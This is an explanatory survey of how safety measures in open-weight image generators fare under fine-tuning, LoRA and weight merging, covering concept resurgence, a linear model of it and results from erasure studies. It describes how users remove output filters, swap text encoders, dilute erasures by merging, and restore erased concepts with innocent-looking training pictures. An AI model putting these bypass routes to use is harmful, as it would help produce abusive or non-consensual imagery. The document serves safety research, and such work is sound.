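# Whether safety training in open image models survives cheap fine-tuning

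## How open image models are made safe and how users change them

A text-to-image model is a program that draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Some companies keep their models on their own computers and sell access, as Google does with Nano Banana. Others publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it at home and change it. These are called open-weight models. Stable Diffusion made them popular in 2022. FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Qwen-Image, from Alibaba, are later examples.

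Developers of open image models try to stop them from producing sexual, violent or abusive pictures. Users then retrain the base model (the version the developer released) to draw in a certain style or show a certain character, and publish the results on model-sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Whether the developer's safety measures survive depends on where in the model they are and on what the retraining changes.

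### From noise to picture

Most open image models are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a captioned picture and feeds the result and the caption to a large neural network, the denoiser. The denoiser predicts which part is noise, and the software adjusts the denoiser's weights to make the next prediction a little better. After many millions of these corrections, the software can use the denoiser to make a picture from pure noise. It subtracts some of the noise the denoiser predicts and repeats this, often a few dozen times, until a clean picture remains. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

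The prompt enters through a second network, the text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion's early versions use CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, a benchmark of how well safety measures hold up under retraining, set out the connection. At each layer $\ell$ where text comes in, the denoiser updates its internal state $h$ like this:

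$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + A_\ell V_\ell$$

Here $V_\ell$ holds features of the encoded words and $A_\ell$ holds attention weights, which set how much each word affects each part of the picture. The prompt therefore influences every denoising step. The encoder usually stays frozen while the denoiser trains, so the encoder roughly represents what words mean, while the denoiser represents what things look like.

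Most software runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions by a factor called the guidance scale. A higher scale produces pictures that follow the prompt more closely. Some safety measures use the same method to push pictures away from a concept.

### What a download changes

When a company runs the model on its own servers, every request passes through them, so the company can reject a prompt, discard a picture before the customer sees it, close an account, or replace the model with a repaired version. None of this works on a downloaded copy. The user has the encoder, the denoiser and the decoder as files, along with a program that runs them in order, and can remove any safety step from that program. The developer also can't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

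In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested the five Stable Diffusion models most downloaded from Hugging Face and the five most downloaded from Civitai as of mid-2024. They generated 24,000 pictures from prompts that asked for nudity, sex, violence or compromising scenes with public figures. They saw no refusals, and on average only 35.5% of a model's pictures counted as safe. A diffusion model always draws something and can't decline in words, so "safe" means that the picture was harmless. The Hugging Face models, all official releases, produced fewer harmful pictures than the user-made models from Civitai. This gap suggests that retraining may make models less safe, but it doesn't measure the effect, because the study did not compare each user-made model with its base model.

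### Four places to put a safety measure

**Training data.** The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes images that a classifier flags, so that the denoiser sees few or no examples of nudity, for instance. Doing this after a model has been trained means retraining it. *VCE* (2025), a paper on erasing concepts from another family of image generators, notes that retraining on a censored set takes a lot of resources and can introduce new biases, and gives this as the reason the field moved on to other methods. Filtering leaves no component in the model for a user to switch off, but a user can later train the model on the kinds of pictures that were removed. Even before any such change, filtering doesn't prevent all unsafe output. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) still got some unsafe pictures from a model whose training set contained no image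 that their classifier had flagged.

**Text encoder.** A developer can also retrain the text encoder so that words for unsafe things no longer lead to unsafe pictures. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained in this way. Friedrich and colleagues trained two models on the same filtered data that differed only in their encoder, and 14.7% of the test pictures were unsafe with ordinary CLIP, against 9.6% with SafeCLIP. The encoder is a separate file, so a user can switch back to the ordinary one if the developer added the safer one after training the denoiser. Switching is harder if the denoiser was trained with the safer encoder from the start, because it has learned to use only that encoder's output.

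Concept erasure changes a finished model so that it no longer draws a chosen thing. In a common version, the developer trains the denoiser until it responds to the unwanted concept as it would to a harmless alternative. Alam and colleagues sort the methods by where they intervene: some remap the encoded prompt before it reaches the attention layers, some weaken the attention response to the concept, and others update the weights more broadly. A few methods also train against hostile prompts, so that a paraphrase doesn't bring the concept back. *When Safety Collides* (2026) notes that editing the weights may lower image quality for harmless prompts as well as unsafe ones. Safety fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it trains the whole model towards harmless pictures without targeting a specific concept.

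A user can't leave out a change to the weights unless the unedited weights are already public and can be downloaded instead. Much of the research on erasure starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose original weights have been in circulation since 2022, so an erased version of that model protects only people who choose to use it. The experiments matter for what they imply about a future model that its developer releases only in erased form.

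The last measure is an **output filter**, a separate program that checks the finished picture. Stable Diffusion came with one. According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), it encodes the picture with CLIP, measures how close the result is to the encoded versions of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "sexual" and "nude", and compares those distances with preset thresholds. Even when it is running, the filter misses many unsafe images. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that collected prompts with unexpectedly harmful results, it flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe, in part because the filter's makers designed it mainly to detect sexual content.

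A user can leave this measure out by running the model without it. The same is true of prompt filters and of safety guidance, which steers each denoising step away from unsafe content and needs no training. Friedrich and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can remove defences that act only during generation. A user has to train away the other measures, knowingly or not: filtered data, changed weights and, in some cases, a safer encoder.

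### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and merging

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the denoiser. The model that Friedrich and colleagues used has 1.2 billion of these weights, which is small by current standards. A standard training program stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, the latest correction, and two running averages of past corrections. At four bytes per number, that takes about 19 gigabytes of memory before any images are loaded, which is more than many home graphics cards have.

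LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each of the chosen weight matrices. Take a matrix $W$ with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so 1,000,000 numbers. A rank-8 add-on consists of two thin matrices, $B$ with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and $A$ with 8 rows and 1,000 columns, and the model then computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

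The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added, but the user trains only $8{,}000 + 8{,}000 = 16{,}000$ numbers, or 1.6% of the million in $W$. In general, a rank-$r$ add-on to an $m \times n$ matrix trains $r(m+n)$ numbers, while full fine-tuning trains $mn$. The share trained shrinks as the matrix grows, so a rank-8 add-on to a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix trains 64,000 numbers out of 16 million, or 0.4%. Every row of $BA$ is a mixture of the same eight rows, so the add-on can't adjust each weight independently. This restriction seems to matter little for teaching a model one style or one face.

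The extra memory for corrections and averages shrinks in the same proportion, and so does the file that the user has to share. People can download an add-on, load it on top of a base model they already have, and adjust its strength by multiplying $BA$ by a factor. They can also load several add-ons at once.

LoRA leaves the base model's weights $W$ unchanged, but the model generates images using the sum $W + BA$. A base model with nudity erased can therefore draw nudity once an add-on is loaded, even though its own file is exactly as the developer released it. Users can also leave out a safety measure that a developer ships as a LoRA.

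Merging combines models without any training. A user can add a LoRA permanently into the base weights, or take two models of the same design and average them number by number:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,W_1 + \lambda\,W_2$$

with $\lambda$ somewhere between 0 and 1. This needs no pictures and little computing power. If $W_1$ has had a concept erased and $W_2$ is the same model before the erasure, the merged weights contain only a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the edit. How much of the erasure then shows in the pictures is a matter for experiment, since a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Merging also muddles a model's history. Someone who merges two merged models may have no idea which training sets went into the result.

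Preference fine-tuning trains an image model to produce images that people, or a model that predicts their preferences, rate higher, usually using comparisons between images generated from the same prompt. Developers use it mostly to make images more attractive and more faithful to the prompt, but it can also make a model more likely to produce harmless images.

### Benign fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and deliberate removal

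"Does safety survive fine-tuning?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The mildest case is benign fine-tuning, in which someone trains a model on harmless images without trying to weaken its safety. Alam and colleagues call this person an "unintentional attacker" and specify that the training set contains no harmful content, the person does not know which concepts the developer suppressed, and the training objective is the ordinary one. In their example, someone takes a model with nudity erased and trains it on classical sculpture or beach photographs. A company could do this to please a customer, see that the pictures look better, and never notice that the model can again draw what its developer removed.

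At the other extreme, a person deliberately undoes the safety training, choosing training images to bring the suppressed content back. The images need not be objectionable. In earlier work that Alam and colleagues cite, an attacker restored an erased concept by training on innocent-looking pictures close to it. The attacker and the beach photographer differ in intent, but the same pictures and training have the same effect on the model whoever chose them.

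A safety measure that fails under benign fine-tuning also fails against deliberate removal, because a determined person can repeat the harmless procedure. But a measure that survives many hobbyists' style add-ons could still fail when someone fine-tunes the model on explicit images. A good result on benign fine-tuning is therefore useful because the measure would prevent accidents, but it is little evidence that the measure would stop criminals.

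Preference fine-tuning doesn't fit anywhere on that scale. The aim is usually harmless, and the prompts may be too, but the training signal is a ranking of pictures, so the outcome depends on which pictures the judges preferred. If a taste model scored bare skin highly, training would push the image model towards bare skin even if nobody asked for it. Results from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless pictures can't show whether this happens.

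### How researchers measure safety

The usual test has three ingredients: a fixed set of prompts, a model that draws a picture for each, and a classifier that judges each picture safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of pictures judged unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues write it as

$$q_G(\theta;\pi) = \Pr_{t\sim\pi,\; y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid t)}\left[\,G(y)=1\,\right]$$

which is the probability that classifier $G$ flags a picture $y$ when model $f$, with weights $\theta$, draws it from a prompt $t$ in the prompt set $\pi$. To see what fine-tuning did, researchers subtract the rate before from the rate after, with $G$ and $\pi$ held fixed.

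The notation shows that the rate depends on the model, the prompt set and the classifier. Changing the prompt set or the classifier changes the rate, often by a lot.

The unsafe rate a study reports depends partly on its prompts. Friedrich and colleagues used 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, which people had written or chosen to draw out unsafe pictures. The model they trained on fully filtered data had an unsafe rate of 1.2% on the harmless prompts and 18.3% on the adversarial ones, which gives the 16.6% they report overall. With an even split between the two kinds of prompt, the same model would have scored just under 10%. Schneider and Hagendorff used 50 prompts, all asking for troubling content, and tried each one 20 times, which partly explains their high rates.

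The measured unsafe rate also depends on the classifier. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers on the pictures from that same model, the rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. The classifiers look for different things. NudeNet detects nudity. Q16 checks whether a picture is closer to a learned notion of "positive" or of "negative". LlavaGuard, a model that reads both images and text, applies a written policy with nine categories, including weapons, self-harm and disasters. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that tools such as NudeNet and Q16 reduce safety to a yes-or-no question and so miss what is wrong with a picture.

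Safety classifiers also make mistakes. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three of them with the labels two people gave 400 generated images after settling their disagreements. Stable Diffusion's own filter matched those labels on 59.0% of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and a commercial-style moderation service on 89.2%. Alam and colleagues had three people label 250 images and found that their combination of NudeNet and LlavaGuard wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe images and missed about 11% of the unsafe ones. It did worst on violence, where it missed 17%.

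The false-alarm rate is probably below 10% in general. If it were 10% on all pictures, a model that never drew anything unsafe would still score 10%, but Friedrich and colleagues' models scored only about 1% on harmless prompts with LlavaGuard alone. False alarms on ordinary pictures must therefore be rare there, and most of the errors presumably fall on borderline pictures of the sort that adversarial prompts produce. For this reason, a change of two or three points on a hostile prompt set deserves some suspicion unless a second classifier shows it too.

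Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Friedrich and colleagues used four classifiers, and although the measured rates differed twofold between them, the model trained on fully filtered data had the lowest rate under all four, and the models trained with more unsafe images had higher rates. A before-and-after difference under one fixed test is therefore more informative than a comparison between 15% in one paper and 30% in another.

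Even in a careful before-and-after test, the unsafe rate reflects both what a model tends to draw and how well it draws. A scene with a blurred or garbled body may be rated safe when a sharper version might not be. Friedrich and colleagues measured 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found the unsafe rate rising by about 6 percentage points a year. They caution that better realism alone could produce such a rise, and suggest that it also explains some of the changes after fine-tuning on attractive pictures. Schneider and Hagendorff found that their models rarely produced harmful pictures of public figures. This was mainly because their models, in 2024, lacked the skill to draw recognisable faces or believable scenes, and not because of any safety measure.

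### NCII and CSAM

Two kinds of picture matter most because they harm particular people. One is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Examples include a private photograph that a former partner posts online and a synthetic nude with a classmate's face.

CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. US federal law still says "child pornography" and defines it as the "visual depiction" of a minor "engaging in sexually explicit conduct", but courts increasingly prefer the newer term, as Judge Lee (2026) explains in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. British law covers AI-generated pictures through older wording. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a "CSA image" as any indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, or one of certain other prohibited images. A pseudo-photograph is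 an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made and whether or not a real child was involved.

To measure a model's unsafe rate for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with the ordinary safety test, a researcher would have to prompt for the material, generate it and store it for the classifier, all of which are crimes. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that creating or possessing CSAM has been illegal in the UK in all contexts, including research, so most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, warns that even well-intentioned testers could commit an offence by inadvertently producing a criminal image.

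The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says ministers can let chosen organisations possess image generators built for CSAM for purposes such as testing. AISI expects the authorised group to be small and the conditions strict. In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. US law on wholly synthetic images is less settled than British law. In the Anderegg case, which concerned images made with Stable Diffusion, the appeals court held in August 2026 that the Constitution protected the defendant's possession of such images at home. The charges of producing and distributing them still stand, however, and testing a model would involve producing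 images.

Academic experiments therefore use adult nudity, violence and similar content as a stand-in. Friedrich and colleagues say that they could not legally train or evaluate on CSAM or NCII, and that their figures shouldn't be taken as evidence of whether a given model produces illegal images. Direct evidence about CSAM has to come from hotlines, police and courts, which record what offenders have made but can't measure how often a given model would produce it.

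## Why training on harmless pictures can restore removed content

After a developer erases a concept from an image model, fine-tuning the model on pictures that don't contain the concept can make it draw the concept again. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. The harmless pictures could have taught the model little about what the concept looks like, so most of that information must have stayed in the weights after the erasure.

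### Deletion and blocking

A developer can delete the information a model needs to draw a concept, or block the concept by leaving that information in the weights and breaking its link to the prompt. An ordinary safety test can't distinguish the two, because in both cases a prompt for a dog produces a picture of something else.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, looked for the difference in seven erasure methods, using ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, the erased concept appeared in fewer than 5% of pictures under every method. They then searched for other inputs that might bring it back. These produced the concept in 71% of pictures for Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new attention weights from a formula, and in 0.6% for gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the concept.

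This suggests that UCE blocks a concept while gradient ascent deletes it. But some of the gradient-ascent models' resistance may come from general damage, because they had also become worse at drawing other things. A classifier recognised the subject in 52% of their pictures of unrelated concepts, compared with 75% for UCE.

Two other papers suggest that blocking is common. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that pictures of an erased concept remain plausible outputs of the edited model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* traces much of the apparent success of unlearning methods to a mismatch between a network's last internal features and the layer that classifies them.

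Liu and Zhang (2025) argue in *Erased or Dormant?* that the weakness comes from what erasure methods aim for. A typical method suppresses the concept for a limited set of prompts, which guarantees nothing about other prompts or slightly different weights. They propose that a method has not removed a concept if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives it any probability above zero. This is closer to a definition of removal than an explanation of the weakness, and it is very strict because a diffusion model gives almost every picture some tiny probability.

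Their experiments don't settle what harmless data can do either. They retrained erased models on pictures of the removed objects, and in one case average recognition rose from 0.5% to 47%. But those pictures could have taught the model the objects from scratch. Ruling that out would require knowing how fast a model that had never seen the objects learns them from the same pictures.

### A linear example

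The following example leaves out most of what a real model contains. It has a single layer, a matrix $W$ that turns a prompt vector $x$ into image features $Wx$. Every prompt vector has length 1, so the dot product of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Let $e$ be the prompt for the unwanted concept. The developer changes the layer's output for $e$ by a vector $d$, using the smallest change to the weights that will do it. The difference between the old layer and the new one is then

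$$D = W_{\text{old}} - W_{\text{new}} = d\,e^{\top}$$

For any other prompt $x$, the output changes by $Dx = (e\cdot x)\,d$, so the edit also affects every harmless prompt that overlaps with $e$. If the cosine between a harmless prompt and $e$ is 0.5, its output changes half as much as the output for $e$. Real models behave similarly. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that erasing one concept affects other concepts, but only those near it.

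Now a user fine-tunes the layer on one harmless prompt $b$, and the training target is what the old model would have produced. The layer's error on $b$ is $Db$. Training corrects this error and nothing else, so at convergence

$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{new}} + D\,b\,b^{\top}$$

The user never trained on $e$, but the output for $e$ has changed too, by

$$D\,b\,(b\cdot e) = (e\cdot b)^2\,d$$

Fine-tuning on $b$ restores a fraction $(e\cdot b)^2$ of the erased output. The cosine $e\cdot b$ is squared because it determines both how much the erasure changed the output for $b$ and how much of the repair to $b$ carries over to $e$. The user recovers 25% of the erased output at cosine 0.5 and 64% at cosine 0.8.

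If several harmless prompts are perpendicular to one another, the fractions they restore add up. Two prompts, each at cosine 0.6 to $e$, restore 36% + 36% = 72%. Twenty at cosine 0.2 would restore 80%, although each alone restores only 4%. A varied set of pictures can therefore restore a concept that none of them closely resembles. The correction for a single prompt has rank 1, so even the smallest LoRA could represent it.

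Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, derive the general rule behind this. If one set of weights could fit both the old and new data, training a linear model to convergence on the new data removes the part of its weight error that lies in the span of the new inputs and leaves the rest unchanged.

The effect is much older than image generators. *Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1995) described neural networks that recovered forgotten associations while learning unrelated tasks. But the effect depends on how the network forgot. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) proved that relearning some associations in a linear network improves the others if the weights drifted at random, but makes them worse if the weights decayed towards zero. In the example above, the erasure pushes $b$ and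 $e$ in the same direction $d$, so repairing one always helps the other, but this need not hold for other kinds of damage.

### The proof in *Unstable Unlearning*

Suriyakumar and colleagues prove a related result for a linear diffusion model. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the directions that the erasure cleared, and $\mathcal{S}$ the directions in which the fine-tuning data push the weights. The part of the training gradient that falls inside $\mathcal{C}$ has a size of at least

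$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})}$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the training picture and $\gamma$ measures how much $\mathcal{S}$ overlaps with $\mathcal{C}$. If $\gamma$ is above zero, fine-tuning moves weights that the erasure had cleared. A small gradient can still move them a long way if the new pictures vary little in those directions, because the loss is nearly flat there.

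Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap between the two sets of directions makes some resurgence inevitable, but their formula supports a weaker claim. They define $\gamma$ by the direction in $\mathcal{S}$ that overlaps least with $\mathcal{C}$, so $\gamma$ is zero if a single fine-tuning direction is perpendicular to $\mathcal{C}$, even if others overlap with it. There is always such a direction when $\mathcal{S}$ has more dimensions than $\mathcal{C}$. The proof also shows only that the weights move, not that they return to their earlier values. They do return in the example above, but only because the training target was the old model's output.

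### Edits that leave less to repair

In the linear example, fine-tuning on $b$ restores the concept only because the erasure also changed the output for $b$. A developer who knows which harmless prompts matter can choose a different edit that changes the output for $e$ by the full $d$ and leaves the output for $b$ unchanged. Fine-tuning on $b$ then has no error to correct. This edit requires a larger change to the weights, about 1.7 times as large at cosine 0.8, which may disturb prompts that the developer didn't think to protect. If $e$ is a linear combination of the protected prompts, no such edit exists, because keeping the linear layer's outputs for those prompts fixed also fixes its output for $e$.

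Benign fine-tuning should undo less of an edit that leaves harmless prompts undisturbed, however shallow the edit is. UCE is consistent with this prediction. Its formula includes terms that preserve chosen prompts, and it kept unrelated concepts most intact of the seven methods Lu and colleagues tested. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments, celebrities it had erased hardly came back after benign fine-tuning.

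Harmless fine-tuning undoes ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which fine-tunes the denoiser, far more readily than UCE (Unified Concept Editing), even though ESD removes concepts more deeply by one measure. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) estimates the height of the barrier between an erased model and the concept, which averaged 258 for ESD models and 146 for UCE models. The test brought the concept back in two of five ESD models and in all eight UCE models. An edit that is easy to bypass deliberately can therefore still be stable under ordinary training.

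UCE and ESD differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove the point. Suriyakumar and colleagues think UCE's removal lasts because it maps the concept directly to a more general one, such as a named celebrity to "a person", and changes only the attention layers.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. After erasing a concept with an ordinary method, they trained the model a little further, allowing only weight changes designed to preserve its outputs for chosen harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned it on harmless pictures and tested for the erased concept at ten checkpoints. When the erasure had changed weights throughout the denoiser, Van Gogh's style no longer returned with the extra training, and golf balls returned at checkpoint 4 instead of checkpoint 1. When the erasure had changed only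 the attention layers, golf balls returned at checkpoint 4 with or without the extra training.

These results support the prediction only in part, perhaps because the extra training is added to an ordinary erasure that harmless data can still undo. Protecting prompts for things that look like golf balls, such as pearls and eggs, delayed the return to checkpoint 4, while protecting prompts for other sports balls delayed it only to checkpoint 2. The relevant overlap seems to be visual, so a developer can't identify it from a list of related words.

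### What the example leaves out

Real models are nonlinear, and this can change the outcome. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a small language model facts about invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Recall of some old facts fell sharply and later partly recovered, even though the new training data didn't include them. In a simplified version of the network, this recovery happened only with normalization, a nonlinear step that rescales a layer's output to a fixed size. The forgetting was accidental rather than deliberate erasure, but the result means that overlap alone can't predict what will come back.

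Real models also have many layers. Two prompts may overlap strongly in one layer and hardly at all in another, so no single cosine can describe how much two concepts overlap. A change in one layer also alters the input to the next.

The training target matters too. People fine-tune on pictures they have collected, not on the old model's output. If the target for $b$ differs from the old output by a vector $r$, the change in the output for $e$ becomes

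$$(e\cdot b)^2\,d + (e\cdot b)\,r$$

The extra term can add to the recovery or cancel it. Photographs of everyday things are probably close to what the old model would have drawn, which makes $r$ small. For a new cartoon style, $r$ could be large, though it might affect the look of the picture more than whether the concept appears.

### Repair, drift or better drawing

The explanation so far is that fine-tuning reverses the erasure because the erasure damaged things required to fit the new data. A rise in the unsafe rate could have at least two other explanations.

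One possible explanation is drift. If an erasure is shallow, almost any change to the weights might undo it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough that the weights could be read directly. They taught each network a set of logical rules, removed one, and trained the network further on the others. The removed rule came back in 46% of runs when they had removed it by gradient ascent, and in 83% when they had subtracted the weight change that learning the rule would produce. It never came back when they had instead trained a fresh network to copy the old one on the remaining rules, which is about as close to deletion as such an experiment gets.

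On average, 96% or more of the weight change during fine-tuning lay along the same line as the change during erasure. For a rule with four inputs, random changes would average about 42%. This is good evidence against drift in these networks, but they are far simpler than an image generator.

The other competing explanation is that the model's general skill improves. Better realism alone can raise the unsafe rate, even if no removed content has come back, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect this effect in their own results.

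Erasure can also damage a model's general ability to draw, which makes the problem worse. Suriyakumar and colleagues excluded one method they tried on unsafe content because it left the model unable to produce any proper images. Had they kept it, any later improvement in drawing would have looked like a loss of safety. But better drawing can't explain every case. When a model again draws an erased celebrity after training on other people's faces, improved realism can't have supplied that particular face.

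To separate repair from skill, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model, one erased and one never erased, on the same pictures in the same way. With $q$ for the unsafe rate, the quantity of interest is

$$\left(q^{\text{after}}_{\text{erased}} - q^{\text{before}}_{\text{erased}}\right) - \left(q^{\text{after}}_{\text{original}} - q^{\text{before}}_{\text{original}}\right)$$

If fine-tuning improves a model's drawing in general, exposed body parts should become more common in pictures from both erased and never-erased models, whereas if it repairs what was erased, only the erased models' rate should rise. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for this comparison. The never-erased model produced exposed body parts in 56.5% of pictures before fine-tuning and in 47% to 53% afterwards, depending on the training set, while the erased models' rates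 rose, so better drawing in general doesn't explain the rise. But all the training pictures in this test were cartoons or anime-style drawings, which are unlikely to make a model more realistic, so the same test with good photographs would be more informative.

The experiment should also include a third copy of the model, from which the researcher has erased something harmless and unrelated to nudity by the same method. This copy would have similar general damage but no edit against nudity, so it would show how much of the rise comes from the model recovering its ability to draw.

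Kim and colleagues also trained two LoRAs on the same five pictures of sneakers, one with the safety edit in place and one without it, then loaded each onto the never-erased model. The LoRA trained with the edit gave 62% harmful images, and the other gave 32%. The linear example predicts a gap in this direction, because a LoRA trained on the erased layer contains the correction $D\,b\,b^{\top}$, which overshoots on a layer that needs no correction. This is one small test, but both LoRAs were trained on the same pictures, so drawing skill learned from those pictures can't explain the difference.

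Another check is to fine-tune models that were trained from the start on filtered data. Nothing was erased from these models, so if fine-tuning on harmless pictures makes them produce unsafe images more often, the cause must be something other than reversed erasure.

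## Experiments with harmless fine-tuning of safety-trained models

Four groups of researchers have removed certain content from an image model, trained the model further on harmless pictures, and counted how often the content came back. Three saw it return in most of their tests, sometimes almost completely. The fourth ran the largest set of tests and also reports a collapse in safety, but its published scores imply much smaller changes.

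### Celebrities, objects and violent scenes

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three of them on version 2.1. They removed 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), the character Iron Man, or a group of unsafe concepts covering hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned each model on other things of the same general kind for 1,000 steps, each of which corrects the weights once based on a small batch of pictures. For the celebrities, they trained on 250 pictures of ten famous people they had not erased. For the unsafe concepts, they trained on prompts that had each produced no inappropriate pictures in ten earlier tries.

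This table gives the percentage of test pictures in which a classifier found the removed content, before and after fine-tuning, for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
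| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Five of the seven methods lost most of their effect on celebrities. UCE lost almost none of its effect, even though the researchers retrained all of the UCE models' weights, a harder test than the LoRA fine-tuning they used for the other methods. When they tried LoRA on UCE models too, the celebrities did not reappear at all.

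UCE's stability on unsafe concepts means much less, because UCE seems to have removed very little to begin with. Its rate was 65% on test prompts that had each produced an inappropriate picture in at least seven of ten earlier tries. The same is true of SalUn, whose rate was 84%. MACE is the only method in the table that removed a large part of the unsafe content and kept it out after fine-tuning.

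Iron Man came back less often, appearing after fine-tuning in 37% of EraseDiff's pictures, 10% of ESD's and none of UCE's, but this test used only five prompts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD again did badly, with rates rising from 29% to 93% for celebrities and from 16% to 78% for unsafe concepts.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also looked for removed objects in pictures of something else, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane. They found some, but in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method.

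The training pictures in these tests were harmless but closely related to what the researchers had removed. Other celebrities probably overlap with an erased celebrity far more than beach photographs do. The researchers also generated the celebrity pictures with a model. If that model was the original Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning trained the erased model to reproduce its own output from before the erasure, which is the most favourable case for recovery in the linear example. A hobbyist's own photographs might restore less of the erased content.

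*The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker mentioned earlier, who restored an erased concept with innocent-looking pictures. According to Alam and colleagues, this attacker knows which categories the developer removed and deliberately chooses closely related ones, so the study provides little evidence of how often erased concepts return by accident.

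### Nudity after training on cartoons

Kim and colleagues used training pictures that were further from the removed content. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD or with SDD, which trains the model to respond to an unwanted concept as if the prompt were empty. Then they fine-tuned the model for 5,000 steps on one of three sets of cartoons: 848 pictures of Pokémon without people, a set in the style of the manga series Naruto, or 1,000 anime illustrations by amateur artists. The anime illustrations contained no nudity, but some had mild sexual overtones.

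The next table shows the percentage of pictures in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts, averaged over four prompt sets, two explicit and two only suggestive. "Full" and "LoRA" describe both the erasure and the later fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Anime illustrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never erased | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, full | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
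| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD, LoRA detached during fine-tuning | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, full | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD, LoRA detached during fine-tuning | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Nudity came back in every ordinary case, even after training on Pokémon, but always at a lower rate than in the model from which it was never erased. It came back most after training on the anime illustrations. This fits the idea that recovery depends on how much the training data overlaps with the removed content, although the three datasets also differ in other ways.

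The illustrations probably also taught the models something new. On a separate set of clean prompts that described people without asking for nudity, the SDD model trained with LoRA rose from 1% to 19%, but the never-erased model also rose, from 14% to 23%. About half of the SDD model's rise could therefore come from the illustrations themselves, and the other half from undoing the erasure.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with ESD models trained to avoid violence and other harmful scenes. Full fine-tuning raised the share of images flagged as inappropriate by the Q16 classifier from 47% to between 61% and 73%. The original model's rate was 82%, so the erasure was weak even before fine-tuning.

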